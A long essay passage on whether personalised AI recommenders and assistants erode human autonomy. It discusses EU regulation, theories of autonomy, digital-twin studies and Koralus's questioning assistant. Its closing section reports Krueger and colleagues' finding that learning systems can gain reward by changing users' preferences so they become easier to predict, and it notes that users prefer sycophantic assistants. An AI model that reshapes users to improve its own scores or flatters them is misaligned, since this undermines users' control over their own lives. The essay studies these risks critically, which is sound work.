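1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their objective or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
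3. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban are non-binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* goes through them in detail. The guidelines add that there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

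The Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour. After amendments from the European Parliament, the ban also covers systems that have that effect unintentionally. A company therefore can't escape the ban just by showing that no engineer meant to manipulate anyone, although it may if the effect was incidental and it took suitable precautions. The influence doesn't have to be hidden either. The ban can apply when a person knows about a technique but cannot resist it, which is closer to Klenk's view than to Susser and colleagues'.

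The last condition excludes most everyday influence. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider its severity, duration and reversibility, and whether small effects add up. For example, the guidelines allow a music service to detect listeners' moods and recommend songs to match, provided it avoids exposing them to too much depressive content.

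Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's prohibited practices, providers should also build safeguards, such as safe design and user control, into a general-purpose chatbot before release if it might manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban would clearly cover a chatbot that tricked a lonely user into handing over his savings. It would not cover Ines's assistant, because losing the habit of choosing is not in itself one of the recognised harms. The ban became enforceable in August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement by early 2026.

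The Digital Services Act has no such harm threshold. Article 25 bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But it covers only services that publish material on their users' behalf, which usually excludes a film service with its own licensed catalogue. It also excludes practices covered by EU consumer or data protection law.

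Article 38 comes closer to Pettit's concern. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed. They don't have to make it the default, or give users any say in what the personalised feed is designed to achieve. In October 2025 a district court in Amsterdam ordered Meta, at the request of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, to stop overriding Dutch users' choice of a feed without profiling.

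Very large platforms must also assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, and regulators have begun to apply the Act to habit-forming design. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against a short-video platform over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system.

The Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026, and it was still a proposal in early December. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 of the proposal would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader that deals with consumers online, which would fill most of the gap that Article 25 leaves. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that the Act, together with a separate proposal on children's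 safety, would put the term "addictive design" into the operative text of EU legislation for the first time.

Article 17 of the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let adults switch off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and some interactions with AI. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Consumer law could then cover the time people lose to a service as well as bad purchases.

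Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticises the Commission for leaving users to turn off addictive features themselves. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because of the disruption to business models and consumers' experience. Among consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in.

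The think tank ITIF (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that there is no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction and that a definition based on "excessive" use could also cover books and television. Neither objection settles whether the features reduce autonomy. People can lose control over their evenings without having a diagnosable disorder, but long viewing times alone don't show that they have lost control.

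The proposal also omits a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which the Commission favoured in its impact assessment and which would have closely matched Susser and colleagues' definition. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the article on advertising covers only profiling that uses sensitive data or targets people the trader knows, with reasonable certainty, to be minors.

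Even if the proposal becomes law, these rules will not cover most of what happens to Ines over two years. They don't stop a skill from fading when the help she received was welcome and accurate. The AI Act's ban also doesn't cover a slow change in her tastes unless someone can trace it to a manipulative technique and a significant harm. The off switch and the non-profiled feed could give her back some control, but only if she wants to use them, and she is happy with things as they are.

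## The case that personal guidance is ordinary influence

On a third view, Ines may well be right to be happy with her evenings. Her assistant influences her much as a well-read friend or a good newspaper would, and people have always lived with that sort of influence. Four independent arguments support this view.

### Everyone's tastes come from somewhere

Suppose Ines likes documentaries because her father watched them on Sundays. A geography teacher got her interested in glaciers, and a magazine editor later sustained that interest. She never agreed to these influences, but hardly anyone would say they reduced her autonomy. It is therefore not obvious why two years of film suggestions from an AI would reduce it.

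Sunstein extends the cafeteria manager's defence in *Nudging and Choice Architecture*. He argues that customs, traditions, markets and even the weather nudge people, so it makes sense to object to particular nudges but not to nudging in general. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that psychologists have found human decisions to depend heavily on context, so it would be naive to imagine a self isolated from outside influence. They also point out that theories that judge autonomy by a person's history have to separate the histories that destroy autonomy from the ordinary causes of behaviour, which is hard to do without being arbitrary.

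Relational accounts of autonomy go further, holding that people become able to govern themselves partly through other people and need surroundings that give them real opportunities to act. A child, for instance, learns to weigh reasons by arguing with her parents. Laitinen and Sahlgren extend this to technology and hold that AI systems can support autonomy as well as hinder it. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) also starts from a self formed in relationships, and considers how generative AI enters three parts of life: what a person produces, the situations she acts in, and how she relates to herself. On a relational account, an assistant's help in finding the words to make up with an estranged friend could count as a gain for Ines.

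But relational accounts also help the critics, because if autonomy depends on a person's surroundings, it matters when one influence replaces many. Ines's father, teacher and editor disagreed with each other, and she knew who they were and roughly what they wanted for her. One ranking system may serve millions of people, each of whom sees only her own screen. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that nudging seemed compatible with liberty at first but threatens autonomy at the scale AI makes possible. It recommends building AI that helps people inquire for themselves, somewhat as Socrates did with his questions. Bailey, in *AI Trustwashing Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, similarly worries that when assistants give one fast, synthesised answer, disagreement becomes harder to find and people become worse at correcting each other's mistakes.

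Anyone who gives this reply concedes that influence alone is no loss and objects instead to having few influences, or hidden ones. The past was not always better in that respect. Someone in a village with one priest and one newspaper heard fewer voices than Ines can find on her phone. Whether personalised ranking narrows what people actually watch is a factual question, which researchers have studied on Netflix and other services.

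### Handing over some choices to make room for others

The second argument is that people can use their autonomy to decide which decisions to make themselves. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave new world?*, argues that AI-powered "choice engines" could preserve autonomy while helping people overcome missing information and their own biases. A choice engine uses facts about a person and her preferences to recommend a choice. For example, she might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and has eight hours of battery life, and get a short list.

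In the 2024 draft of the article, Sunstein describes telling ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and asking which breed to get. It listed eight. He thought the answer matched his tastes almost perfectly, though Labradors, his favorite, came second.

His more serious reason for wanting personal guidance is that guidance for everyone often affects the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people without self-control problems than on people with them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same defect, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them. A choice engine could leave people alone if they don't need help. It could also correct for present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to later costs and benefits, by pointing out, for example, that a car costing $800 more today would save $8,000 in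 fuel over ten years.

The time Ines saves on comparing cars can go to something she cares about. *Human autonomy with AI in the loop* (Catena, Tummolini and Santucci, 2025) offers a philosophical version of this thought, adopting Daniel Dennett's idea of autonomy as self-control. Dennett borrowed the term "degree of freedom" from engineering, where it means an independent way something can move. *Autonomy Freedom and Control*, an essay based on his work, describes a robot arm with five degrees of freedom, because it can turn at the base, bend at three joints, and open or close its pincer. Extra joints are useful only to someone who can control them. Similarly, a catalogue of 6,000 films gives Ines many possible evenings, but she has little control over which one she gets if she can't search the catalogue.

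A filter can increase a viewer's self-control. But Catena and colleagues argue that a recommender system can also act as a remote control, restricting some of her choices to options that someone else has left open. If she asks for documentaries under an hour and gets them, she is in control. She has less control if the service hides the documentaries because thrillers keep her watching longer.

Sunstein's choice engines also vary in how much they leave to the user. With pensions, one engine might offer employees a menu of suitable plans. A moderately paternalistic one might show an "are you sure?" prompt and require several clicks before anyone could pick a plan with high fees. A highly paternalistic one might forbid that plan altogether, which is not ordinary influence. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) still thinks choice engines can respect freedom, but he warns that self-interested companies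 could use them to exploit people's biases, and he asks for legal safeguards.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay written in response, objects even to the well-meaning version. Sunstein relies on John Stuart Mill's claim that people know their own circumstances best, which AI might one day make false. But Mill also thought that judgement, like a muscle, grows only with use. The essay's less familiar objection is that someone has to decide what counts as a bias, since Sunstein wants choice engines to recommend what people would choose if they had enough information and no biases. Suppose Ines spends £300 on a weekend with friends and pays nothing into her pension that month. This may be present bias, or she may simply value her friends more than a slightly richer old age. If the engine's design determines which it is, she may come to accept its answer and think that she has become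 more rational.

That objection has little force for refrigerators, because Ines and the engine can both calculate the money involved, but it has much more for friendships and careers. Mill's point about practice depends on what Ines does with the attention she saves. Someone who delegates her insurance and spends the evening thinking about a career change is still using her judgement. But Ines also lets the assistant suggest how to reply to friends and which jobs to apply for, and these are hard to describe as chores she delegated to save attention.

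### People are harder to sway than critics assume

The third argument is that Ines can look after herself. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that mass persuasion is difficult because people have psychological mechanisms of "open vigilance", which let them accept useful information and reject harmful messages.

In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier argues partly from evolution. If listening to others had done people more harm than good, they would have evolved to stop. Chimpanzees usually ignore a person who points to something, while humans take in far more from each other, and Mercier thinks they can do so safely because they check what they are told. In experiments, people who feel certain of a wrong answer to a trick question change their minds quite easily when they hear a good argument for the right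 one. A well-known study found that some supporters of the Iraq War became more supportive after learning that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but Mercier knows of only about two such backfires among dozens or even hundreds of experiments.

Evidence from recent elections is consistent with this view. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence on generative AI in the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen. Some experiments that altered people's social media feeds also found no change in their political opinions.

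People can be especially wary of machines. They sometimes discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than humans, which researchers call "algorithm aversion". Other experiments have found the reverse, called "algorithm appreciation". MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an attempt to reconcile the two, based on 163 studies and more than 82,000 reactions. People preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than a human and didn't think the task called for personal treatment. They were happy for it to detect fraud but resisted it in therapy and job interviews. If that pattern holds, people will resist AI most in the parts of life where losing control would matter most.

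The resistance seems to be fading, however. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people across two decades. The average aversion was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies. Designers can reduce it further. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion to algorithms and found that they worked overall. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, surveyed experiments in economics and found that people both reject useful systems and rely on poor ones.

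Wariness of machines, like reactance, depends on people noticing that there is something to resist. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which a chatbot sold as well as professional human agents, but purchases fell when it disclosed that it was a machine. People may not resist a ranked list of films, because it doesn't look like an attempt to persuade them.

Mercier's theory has a further limit as a defence of Ines's autonomy. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are not gullible but doubts that deception is therefore rare or unsuccessful. Even if Mercier is right about deception, vigilant people still trust sources that have served them well, as Ines does when she follows an assistant with a good record. Open vigilance protects her from bad advice, but the erosion view is mainly about good advice. The assistant is now one of her trusted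 sources. Mercier says in the interview that people depend on such sources to sort information for them, and that this arrangement would fail if the sources became unreliable.

### How well do the systems know anyone?

The fourth argument is that the erosion view overestimates AI systems. It assumes that a system can use its information about Ines to make better choices for her than she would make. The best evidence comes from "digital twins", language models that are given a lot of information about a real person and then answer questions as that person would. Companies sell them for market research, and some people hope they will one day negotiate or even go on dates on a person's behalf.

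*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) tested digital twins in 19 preregistered studies with 1,784 people. Each person had already answered more than 500 questions on topics including personality, money and reasoning. The researchers gave all of each person's answers to a language model, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to make that person's twin. They then asked the people and their twins new questions covering 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

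They measured accuracy by how far each twin's answer was from its human's. If Ines answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.83. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who score higher than others also have higher-scoring twins. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
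|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and politics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, only random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins were therefore no more accurate with hundreds of answers than with 14 demographic facts. The answers did make them better at telling people apart, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. If the model answers 3 for both, it is off by one each time. If it answers 3 and 5, it is off by the same amount but puts the two people in the right order.

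The researchers then looked for patterns in the errors and found five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- Stereotyping: a twin with all of a person's answers was closer to one with only her demographic facts than it was to her. In the words of a press release on Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, twins tended to answer as an average "woman" and not as an individual.
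- Representation bias: twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- Ideological bias: twins were more trusting of other people than their humans were. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms, and thought online targeting less of an intrusion on their privacy.
- Hyper-rationality: twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly, including ones that their humans got wrong.

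These results count against any claim that a system knows Ines better than she knows herself. They are less relevant to a streaming service, which only has to guess what she will play next and has seen her make that choice hundreds of times. Newer models may do better, although replacing GPT-4.1 with others, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not help much. Results were more encouraging in an earlier project, where twins based on two-hour interviews reproduced people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as the people themselves did when asked again. But Peng and colleagues note that that project's data are not public.

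A system's poor knowledge of a person does little to protect her, though, because it can steer her without understanding her. The twins' errors also tend to be in the same direction. An assistant with the same faults would suggest what a typical woman of Ines's age and education would want, and if she followed its suggestions she would become a little more typical. An AI agent that accepted online targeting as readily as the twins did might allow tracking that she would have refused. Peng and colleagues warn that people could make important decisions based on an "illusion of personalization". People under that illusion have less reason to check whether the suggestions suit them.

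So the fourth argument is a reason to worry less that Ines will end up with a guardian that really knows best, and more that she will defer to one that only seems to know best.

### Would it help to choose the ranking?

If the problem is that one company's ranking serves everybody, an obvious remedy is to let people pick a different one. The social network Bluesky already lets users subscribe to different feeds. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, used data from 284 participants in the United States to test whether people can make that choice well.

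Participants chose between lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with varying probabilities. Schleef first measured how much risk each person liked, to work out which lotteries would suit them. In each round, a program selected ten of 20 lotteries and ranked them. One algorithm ranked them by how well they suited the participant. The other, which Schleef calls the platform algorithm, also counted what each lottery would cost the platform to pay out. For example, a cautious person might like a safe lottery worth $4.50 on average as much as a risky one worth $5.50. The platform algorithm would rank the safe one higher because it costs the platform a dollar less on average.

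Participants used each algorithm for ten rounds. The algorithms were labeled only "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2", and participants were not told what either was designed to do. Schleef then gave each participant $1, which they could keep or spend to raise their chance of getting the algorithm they preferred for the last ten rounds. Leaving the chances at 50-50 was free, and guaranteeing one algorithm cost the full dollar.

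With the platform's algorithm, people chose lotteries worth roughly $5.30 on average instead of $6. They took the top-ranked lottery 21.3% of the time, compared with 44.6% with the algorithm that served them. They spent about 18 seconds on each choice with either algorithm. On average they paid $0.14 towards getting the better algorithm, but the amount they paid was almost unrelated to how much it had helped them. Schleef concludes that offering people a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect them.

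The lack of a link between payment and benefit doesn't show that participants couldn't tell the algorithms apart. By Schleef's calculation, paying made financial sense only if the two algorithms differed by more than $2 per choice, and they didn't differ by that much for anyone. A participant who knew exactly which algorithm served her better, and cared only about the money, would therefore have paid nothing, whether it gained her 20 cents or a dollar. Participants did lean towards the better algorithm on average, and they were more willing to take its first suggestion.

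Comparing the algorithms was also easier in the experiment than it usually is, because participants used both, one after the other, and could see the probabilities. Ines has used one assistant for two years and has never seen what another would have suggested.

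## Can good advice that people welcome reduce their autonomy?

If somebody fixed every fault in Ines's assistant, so that its advice was always good for her and she always welcomed it, defenders of personal guidance would call that a gain. On the erosion view, she could still be losing control of her life.

### The earring that is always right

*The Whispering Earring*, a short story in the blogger Scott Alexander's post *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), is about such an adviser. The earring's first advice to anyone who puts it on is "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, it never repeats the suggestion. It has no aims of its own and tells her only what will make her happiest. Its advice isn't always the best possible, but it is always better than what she would have thought of alone. It advises her on major decisions at first, then on bedtimes and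 breakfast, and eventually dictates single muscle movements, which she follows by reflex.

The records cover 274 wearers, none of whom regretted following the earring's advice. Most became rich and well loved. But the priests who prepared their bodies for burial found that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning, had wasted away. A visiting sage learned this, talked with the earring for two hours, then took it off and recommended locking it in the deepest vault.

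Scott Alexander later said he had meant his story "The Whispering Earring" to warn people about becoming too powerful themselves. Most readers have taken it as a warning about handing over one's decisions, because every step was reasonable and yet by the end the wearer wasn't deciding anything. One early commenter saw no problem, since somebody was living a good life and she thought it hardly mattered who. Alexander asked in reply whether she would swallow a worm that would eat her brain, take over her goals and then live a better version of her life.

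In 2026 a defender of the earring gave a fuller answer. The wearers go on living recognisable human lives after their reasoning brains have gone, so the defender argued that the information that made them who they were must be in the earring. On this reading, the earring has copied them, like a mind-uploading machine, and anyone who thinks survival depends on continuity of goals, memories and character rather than on brain tissue has no reason to be horrified. The defender also compared the earring to ADHD medication, which helps people do what they already wanted to do.

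Critics replied that a copy of a person would make the decisions she would have made, including the bad ones. The earring makes better decisions, so they come from a different process. Similarly, a chess champion who copied a computer's moves would win more games, but he would be doing less of the playing himself. The defender pointed out that medication also improves decisions, but someone on medication still weighs her options herself, while the wearer has stopped doing so. The copying argument also depends on the wearers' characters staying the same, and the story doesn't specify whether they did.

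Some goals include doing the thinking yourself. A commenter in 2012 gave the example of a sudoku. Someone who wants to solve it doesn't get what she wants if the earring reads out the numbers. Similarly, if Ines wants to be a good friend, working out for herself what to say after a quarrel may be part of what she wants.

In any case, the copying argument does little to defend today's assistants. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested were poor copies of the people they were modeled on, so Ines can't assume that a copy of her is continuing the thinking she has given up.

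### Three theories, one earring

A wearer who is glad to obey passes Frankfurt's endorsement test for as long as she can have attitudes towards her own desires. By the end of the story she probably can't, because she has little left but reflexes. Dworkin's later version, which requires only the ability to question one's desires, gives much the same result. Endorsement theories therefore imply that her autonomy is intact for years before she loses it entirely.

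On a historical theory, whether the wearer was autonomous depends on what she knew. The earring warned her, but the priests didn't admit what they had seen until the sage questioned them, so she had probably never heard about the brains. Christman's test is whether she would have resisted her growing dependence if she had attended to it. Some wearers would have, while the defender from 2026 would be tempted to put the earring on even knowing everything. So two wearers with identical lives could get opposite verdicts.

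On an options theory, the first relevant fact is that the earring never removes an option. Raz also requires suitable mental abilities, which the wearer lacks by the end, but in the early years she has them and plenty of options. On Wall's stricter conception, people have to keep making their own decisions, so she would start losing autonomy much sooner, perhaps when the earring starts choosing her breakfast. On the looser conception, she could count as autonomous to the end, provided she knew what she was agreeing to.

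All three theories give grounds to condemn the last stage, but the wasted brains make that too easy. A commenter complained about this in 2012 and imagined a subtler device, a pair of glasses that makes good choices attractive. Salad tastes wonderful, a bad business partner looks shifty, and the wearer sets the strength of the effect with a knob. The theories differ on cases like that one, and on the middle of Alexander's story, when the wearer is healthy, capable and obedient. Ines's case also falls somewhere in that middle stage.

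### Sour grapes

Asking Ines whether she is happy with the arrangement wouldn't settle the matter, because people's preferences can adapt to what is available to them. In the fable of the sour grapes, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences of this kind adaptive in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016). If all that matters is satisfying wants, the fox loses nothing by going without. But he thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. The foreword to Elster's book considers the extreme case, in which people's preferences could adapt to anything. Every policy would then satisfy them, so their satisfaction couldn't help anyone choose between policies.

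Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the position of women. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she described malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water, who apparently felt no anger about their situation until they learned about their rights from a government programme. Their earlier lack of complaint did not show that they had enough.

Still, everyone adjusts to circumstances, and Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few critics dismiss such preferences altogether. Someone who accepts that she will never be a concert pianist, and deliberately takes up choral singing, has adapted in a way that seems admirable. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) distinguishes her from the fox by whether the preference depends on its explanation staying hidden. The singer can say exactly why she changed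 course, but the fox has to believe that the grapes are sour, because he would still want them if he admitted that his real reason was that he couldn't reach them.

Colburn borrows another example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. A viewer who finds out may still want ice cream, but the explanation for her desire changes. Either she now has her own reasons for wanting it, or she has a craving she would rather not have.

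*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad. But that appraisal may have adapted too. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to be obedient, who doesn't want to wash the dishes and disapproves of herself for not wanting to. Friedman thinks the wife's reluctance may be more autonomous than her disapproval of it.

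Unlike the fox, who can't reach the grapes, Ines can still reach the whole catalogue, but she may have become less able or less willing to search it. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) calls the advanced stage of this "preference inversion", in which people experience their dependence as a preference rather than a lack. Its theoretical model predicts that, over time, people will find it harder and more uncomfortable to manage without AI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that an AI system can act on a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing her capacity to revise it. For example, if Ines once asked for relaxing evenings, the system may keep providing them long after she would have wanted something else.

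### Taking people at their word

If Ines's contentment can't count in her favour, it is hard to see what she could say in her own defence. A critic who has already decided that she is dependent can treat both complaints and their absence as evidence. He may then feel entitled to overrule her for her own good, which would itself reduce her control over her life.

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that "surface consent" is not evidence of autonomy, because a person under pressure can announce her decision firmly, and someone who has gradually outsourced her judgement can be entirely satisfied. But it also warns that labelling people as vulnerable licenses others to override what those people say they need. It says AI systems should treat a user's account of her own situation as evidence rather than as a symptom.

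The two demands are compatible if Ines's satisfaction is weak evidence about whether she has lost control. She would probably say she was happy either way, so her saying it shouldn't change anyone's mind much. For the same reason, a critic can't use it to conclude that she has lost control, and needs other evidence, such as how she copes when the assistant is unavailable.

Even if advice reduces people's autonomy, that alone doesn't entitle anyone to intervene. At the end of *The Whispering Earring*, the authorities rather paternalistically locked the earring away from everyone, even though the sage had taken testimony from living wearers and the story records no complaint from any of them. Someone could share the sage's alarm and still think the authorities should have left the earring available, with a warning that described the priests' findings.

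### Telling harmless deference from loss

Four tests use evidence beyond people's satisfaction with the advice. They overlap with conditions proposed by Xu and colleagues, Colburn and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*.

*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes Theodore, who wants a decent pension but doesn't want to learn about investing. He leaves most of the decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, and spends his time on things he finds more rewarding. His investment skills stay undeveloped, but nobody should criticise him for that. He can also check his returns against the market without knowing how to pick a share. Deferring to an adviser on moral questions is harder to defend. Someone who always does so on serious ethical choices, and can only repeat the adviser's reasons, has arguably failed to develop an important part of themselves.

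Erler and Müller consider the reply that the adviser might be part of Theodore's mind. According to the extended mind thesis, which is controversial, an outside resource can count as part of someone's thinking if it is reliably at hand and the person uses it routinely and accepts what it provides more or less automatically. Oddly, this implies that the less Theodore checks the advice, the stronger his claim that the reasoning is his own.

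**Can she stop relying on the advice without much difficulty?** Ines can ignore any suggestion, but *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* points out that this freedom applies only to each exchange, while the share of advice she follows can grow over the whole relationship. The paper gives the example of a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right. A year later, the driver can't work out the route alone, although her goals haven't changed. Wiping the assistant's memory may reduce her reliance on it, but won't restore her ability to find the route herself.

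The same paper distinguishes what a person gets with her adviser from what she could still secure no matter what it told her. The earring's wearer gets very good results, but there is almost nothing left that she could secure regardless of its advice, because she would follow that advice even if it turned bad.

**Does Ines understand why she chose?** She may say she just felt like a thriller, even though the assistant suggested it because of an early meeting and a friend's email. She doesn't need to know this every time, but she should be able to find out and understand the answer.

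One test, adapted from Colburn's point about hidden explanations, is whether Ines would approve of her desire after learning how it arose. Suppose she learns that she started watching thrillers because the service ranked them first to keep people watching. If she doesn't mind and still enjoys them for the plots, she now has her own reasons for watching. This test is better than asking whether she is satisfied, because she gets the relevant facts first, but it can't guarantee that the standards she judges by are independent.

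| | Judge the adviser? | Withdraw? | Understand the choice? | Approve of its origin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theodore's pension | Yes, by results | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Ines's films | Yes | Yes, with some effort | Only sometimes | Nobody has asked her |
| Ines's friendships and job applications | Less and less | At a growing cost | Only sometimes | Nobody has asked her |
| The earring, late on | No | No | No | She can no longer consider it |

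The tests don't specify how much downside is tolerable, and applying them strictly would rule out too much. Most patients can't judge a surgeon's technique, for instance, but other surgeons and regulators can. Deference is safer when someone independent can check the adviser, even if the person deferring can't.

### An assistant that asks questions

An assistant might also help people pass these tests. Philipp Koralus proposes such an assistant in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*. The paper starts from the dilemma that people may find modern life too complicated to act effectively without AI, but may drift into "autocomplete for life" if they use it, with their priorities coming from somewhere else.

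Koralus responds that a question can change someone's mind and still leave the new opinion fully her own, whoever asks it. Many philosophy students start out thinking that knowledge is justified true belief. Then a teacher asks whether someone who looks at a stopped watch at noon, when it happens to show noon, knows the time. Most students decide that he doesn't, and they give up the definition without anyone telling them to.

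The aim is what Koralus calls "erotetic equilibrium" (erotetic means to do with questions). A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it after considering any of an appropriate range of questions. Nudges can disturb this equilibrium, as in Koralus's example of a hurried customer who usually orders fish and vegetables from a delivery app and would choose the same after careful thought. A large banner showing what is popular today makes him afraid of missing out, so he orders something else. The banner removes no options and may be accurate, but he would not keep his new choice if he thought it over.

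Koralus's model for an AI assistant is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has considered the main questions and accepts that she may answer them differently. If Ines asked which job to apply for, such an assistant might ask whether she would still want the first one if it had a duller title. It wouldn't tell her what she must do. *Who's in Charge?* counts such advice as bypassing a user's own judgement. Koralus also wants people to own and control their assistants, keep their conversations private and choose among competing systems, which would partly address Pettit's worry about domination.

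Another reason to prefer questions is that, as Koralus notes, people partly discover their values by making decisions. If so, which career suits Ines may not be settled until she has thought it through, and an assistant that supplies the answer would be helping to create her preference rather than reporting it.

Koralus acknowledges that questions can manipulate people as well as statements can, and that too many of them cause paralysis. People therefore also need surroundings in which the easy choice is usually a good one, like a sensibly stocked fridge. The assistant also needs views of its own, because a tutor's opinion of the subject guides which questions come up. Its choice of questions therefore still steers people to some extent. Ines is unlikely to notice a question the assistant never asked, though she can reject an answer she dislikes.

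*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) makes the more modest proposal that people should treat an AI system's output as one reason among others rather than a replacement for their own judgement. In an earlier example, Ines chose well 70% of the time alone and 80% with the assistant. Suppose now that 70% is the accuracy of her own opinion and 80% the accuracy of the assistant's, that she is choosing between two jobs, only one of which is right for her, and that their mistakes are independent. When she and the assistant agree, they are right about 90% of the time. When they disagree, the assistant is right only about 63% of the time. She should still follow it if she has to choose at once, but the disagreement is a sign that the decision deserves more thought. She gets that warning only if she forms her own opinion first.

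The earring removes this benefit. It always gives better advice than she could give herself, so her own opinion can't improve the result. The only reason left to think things through is the value of deciding for oneself, and people who see no such value will probably still find the earring attractive.

Many people may not want an assistant that makes them think. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then chose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was the most popular, chosen by 54.6%. People may like a patient tutor more than a challenging chatbot, and a short conversation gives them little time to appreciate either. But if people mostly prefer agreement, companies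 have little commercial reason to build Koralus's assistant, and forcing it on users who would rather have answers would be paternalistic too.

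## Does a system that learns from choices also change them?

Ines's streaming service scores well when it correctly predicts what she will play. Its score rises if it learns more about her tastes, but also if she becomes easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a target such as accuracy rewards both. A company may want the service only to learn her tastes better, but that is hard to express as a number.

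An audience can also become easier to predict without anyone's tastes changing. If a news site's inflammatory headlines drive away moderate readers, its predictions may improve just because those readers were harder to predict. This differs from a preference shift, which is a change in what the remaining readers want.

### An incentive that nobody planned

Krueger and colleagues built a simple test of whether a learning program would change its own task. In each round, the program had to predict two random numbers. Both averaged zero, so the best guess for that round was zero for each. But if the program guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would vary less in the next round, making the program's later errors smaller. The program didn't learn to do this under ordinary training, which corrects each guess only by its own error.

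The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies whose guesses happened to make later rounds easier now scored well and multiplied. Programs often learned to make such guesses, even though the researchers had not changed the target.

A company that tries out several recommenders for a month and keeps the one that leads to the most viewing is doing a similar selection by hand. If one version wins partly because it changes its users, the company may adopt it without knowing why it won.

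In a simulated news service, population-based training also made readers' interests drift sooner and further. Krueger and colleagues had built some drift into the simulation, so this result shows only that selection can increase drift. They also tried moving each program between separate copies of its environment, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This method worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

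### The next click and the long run

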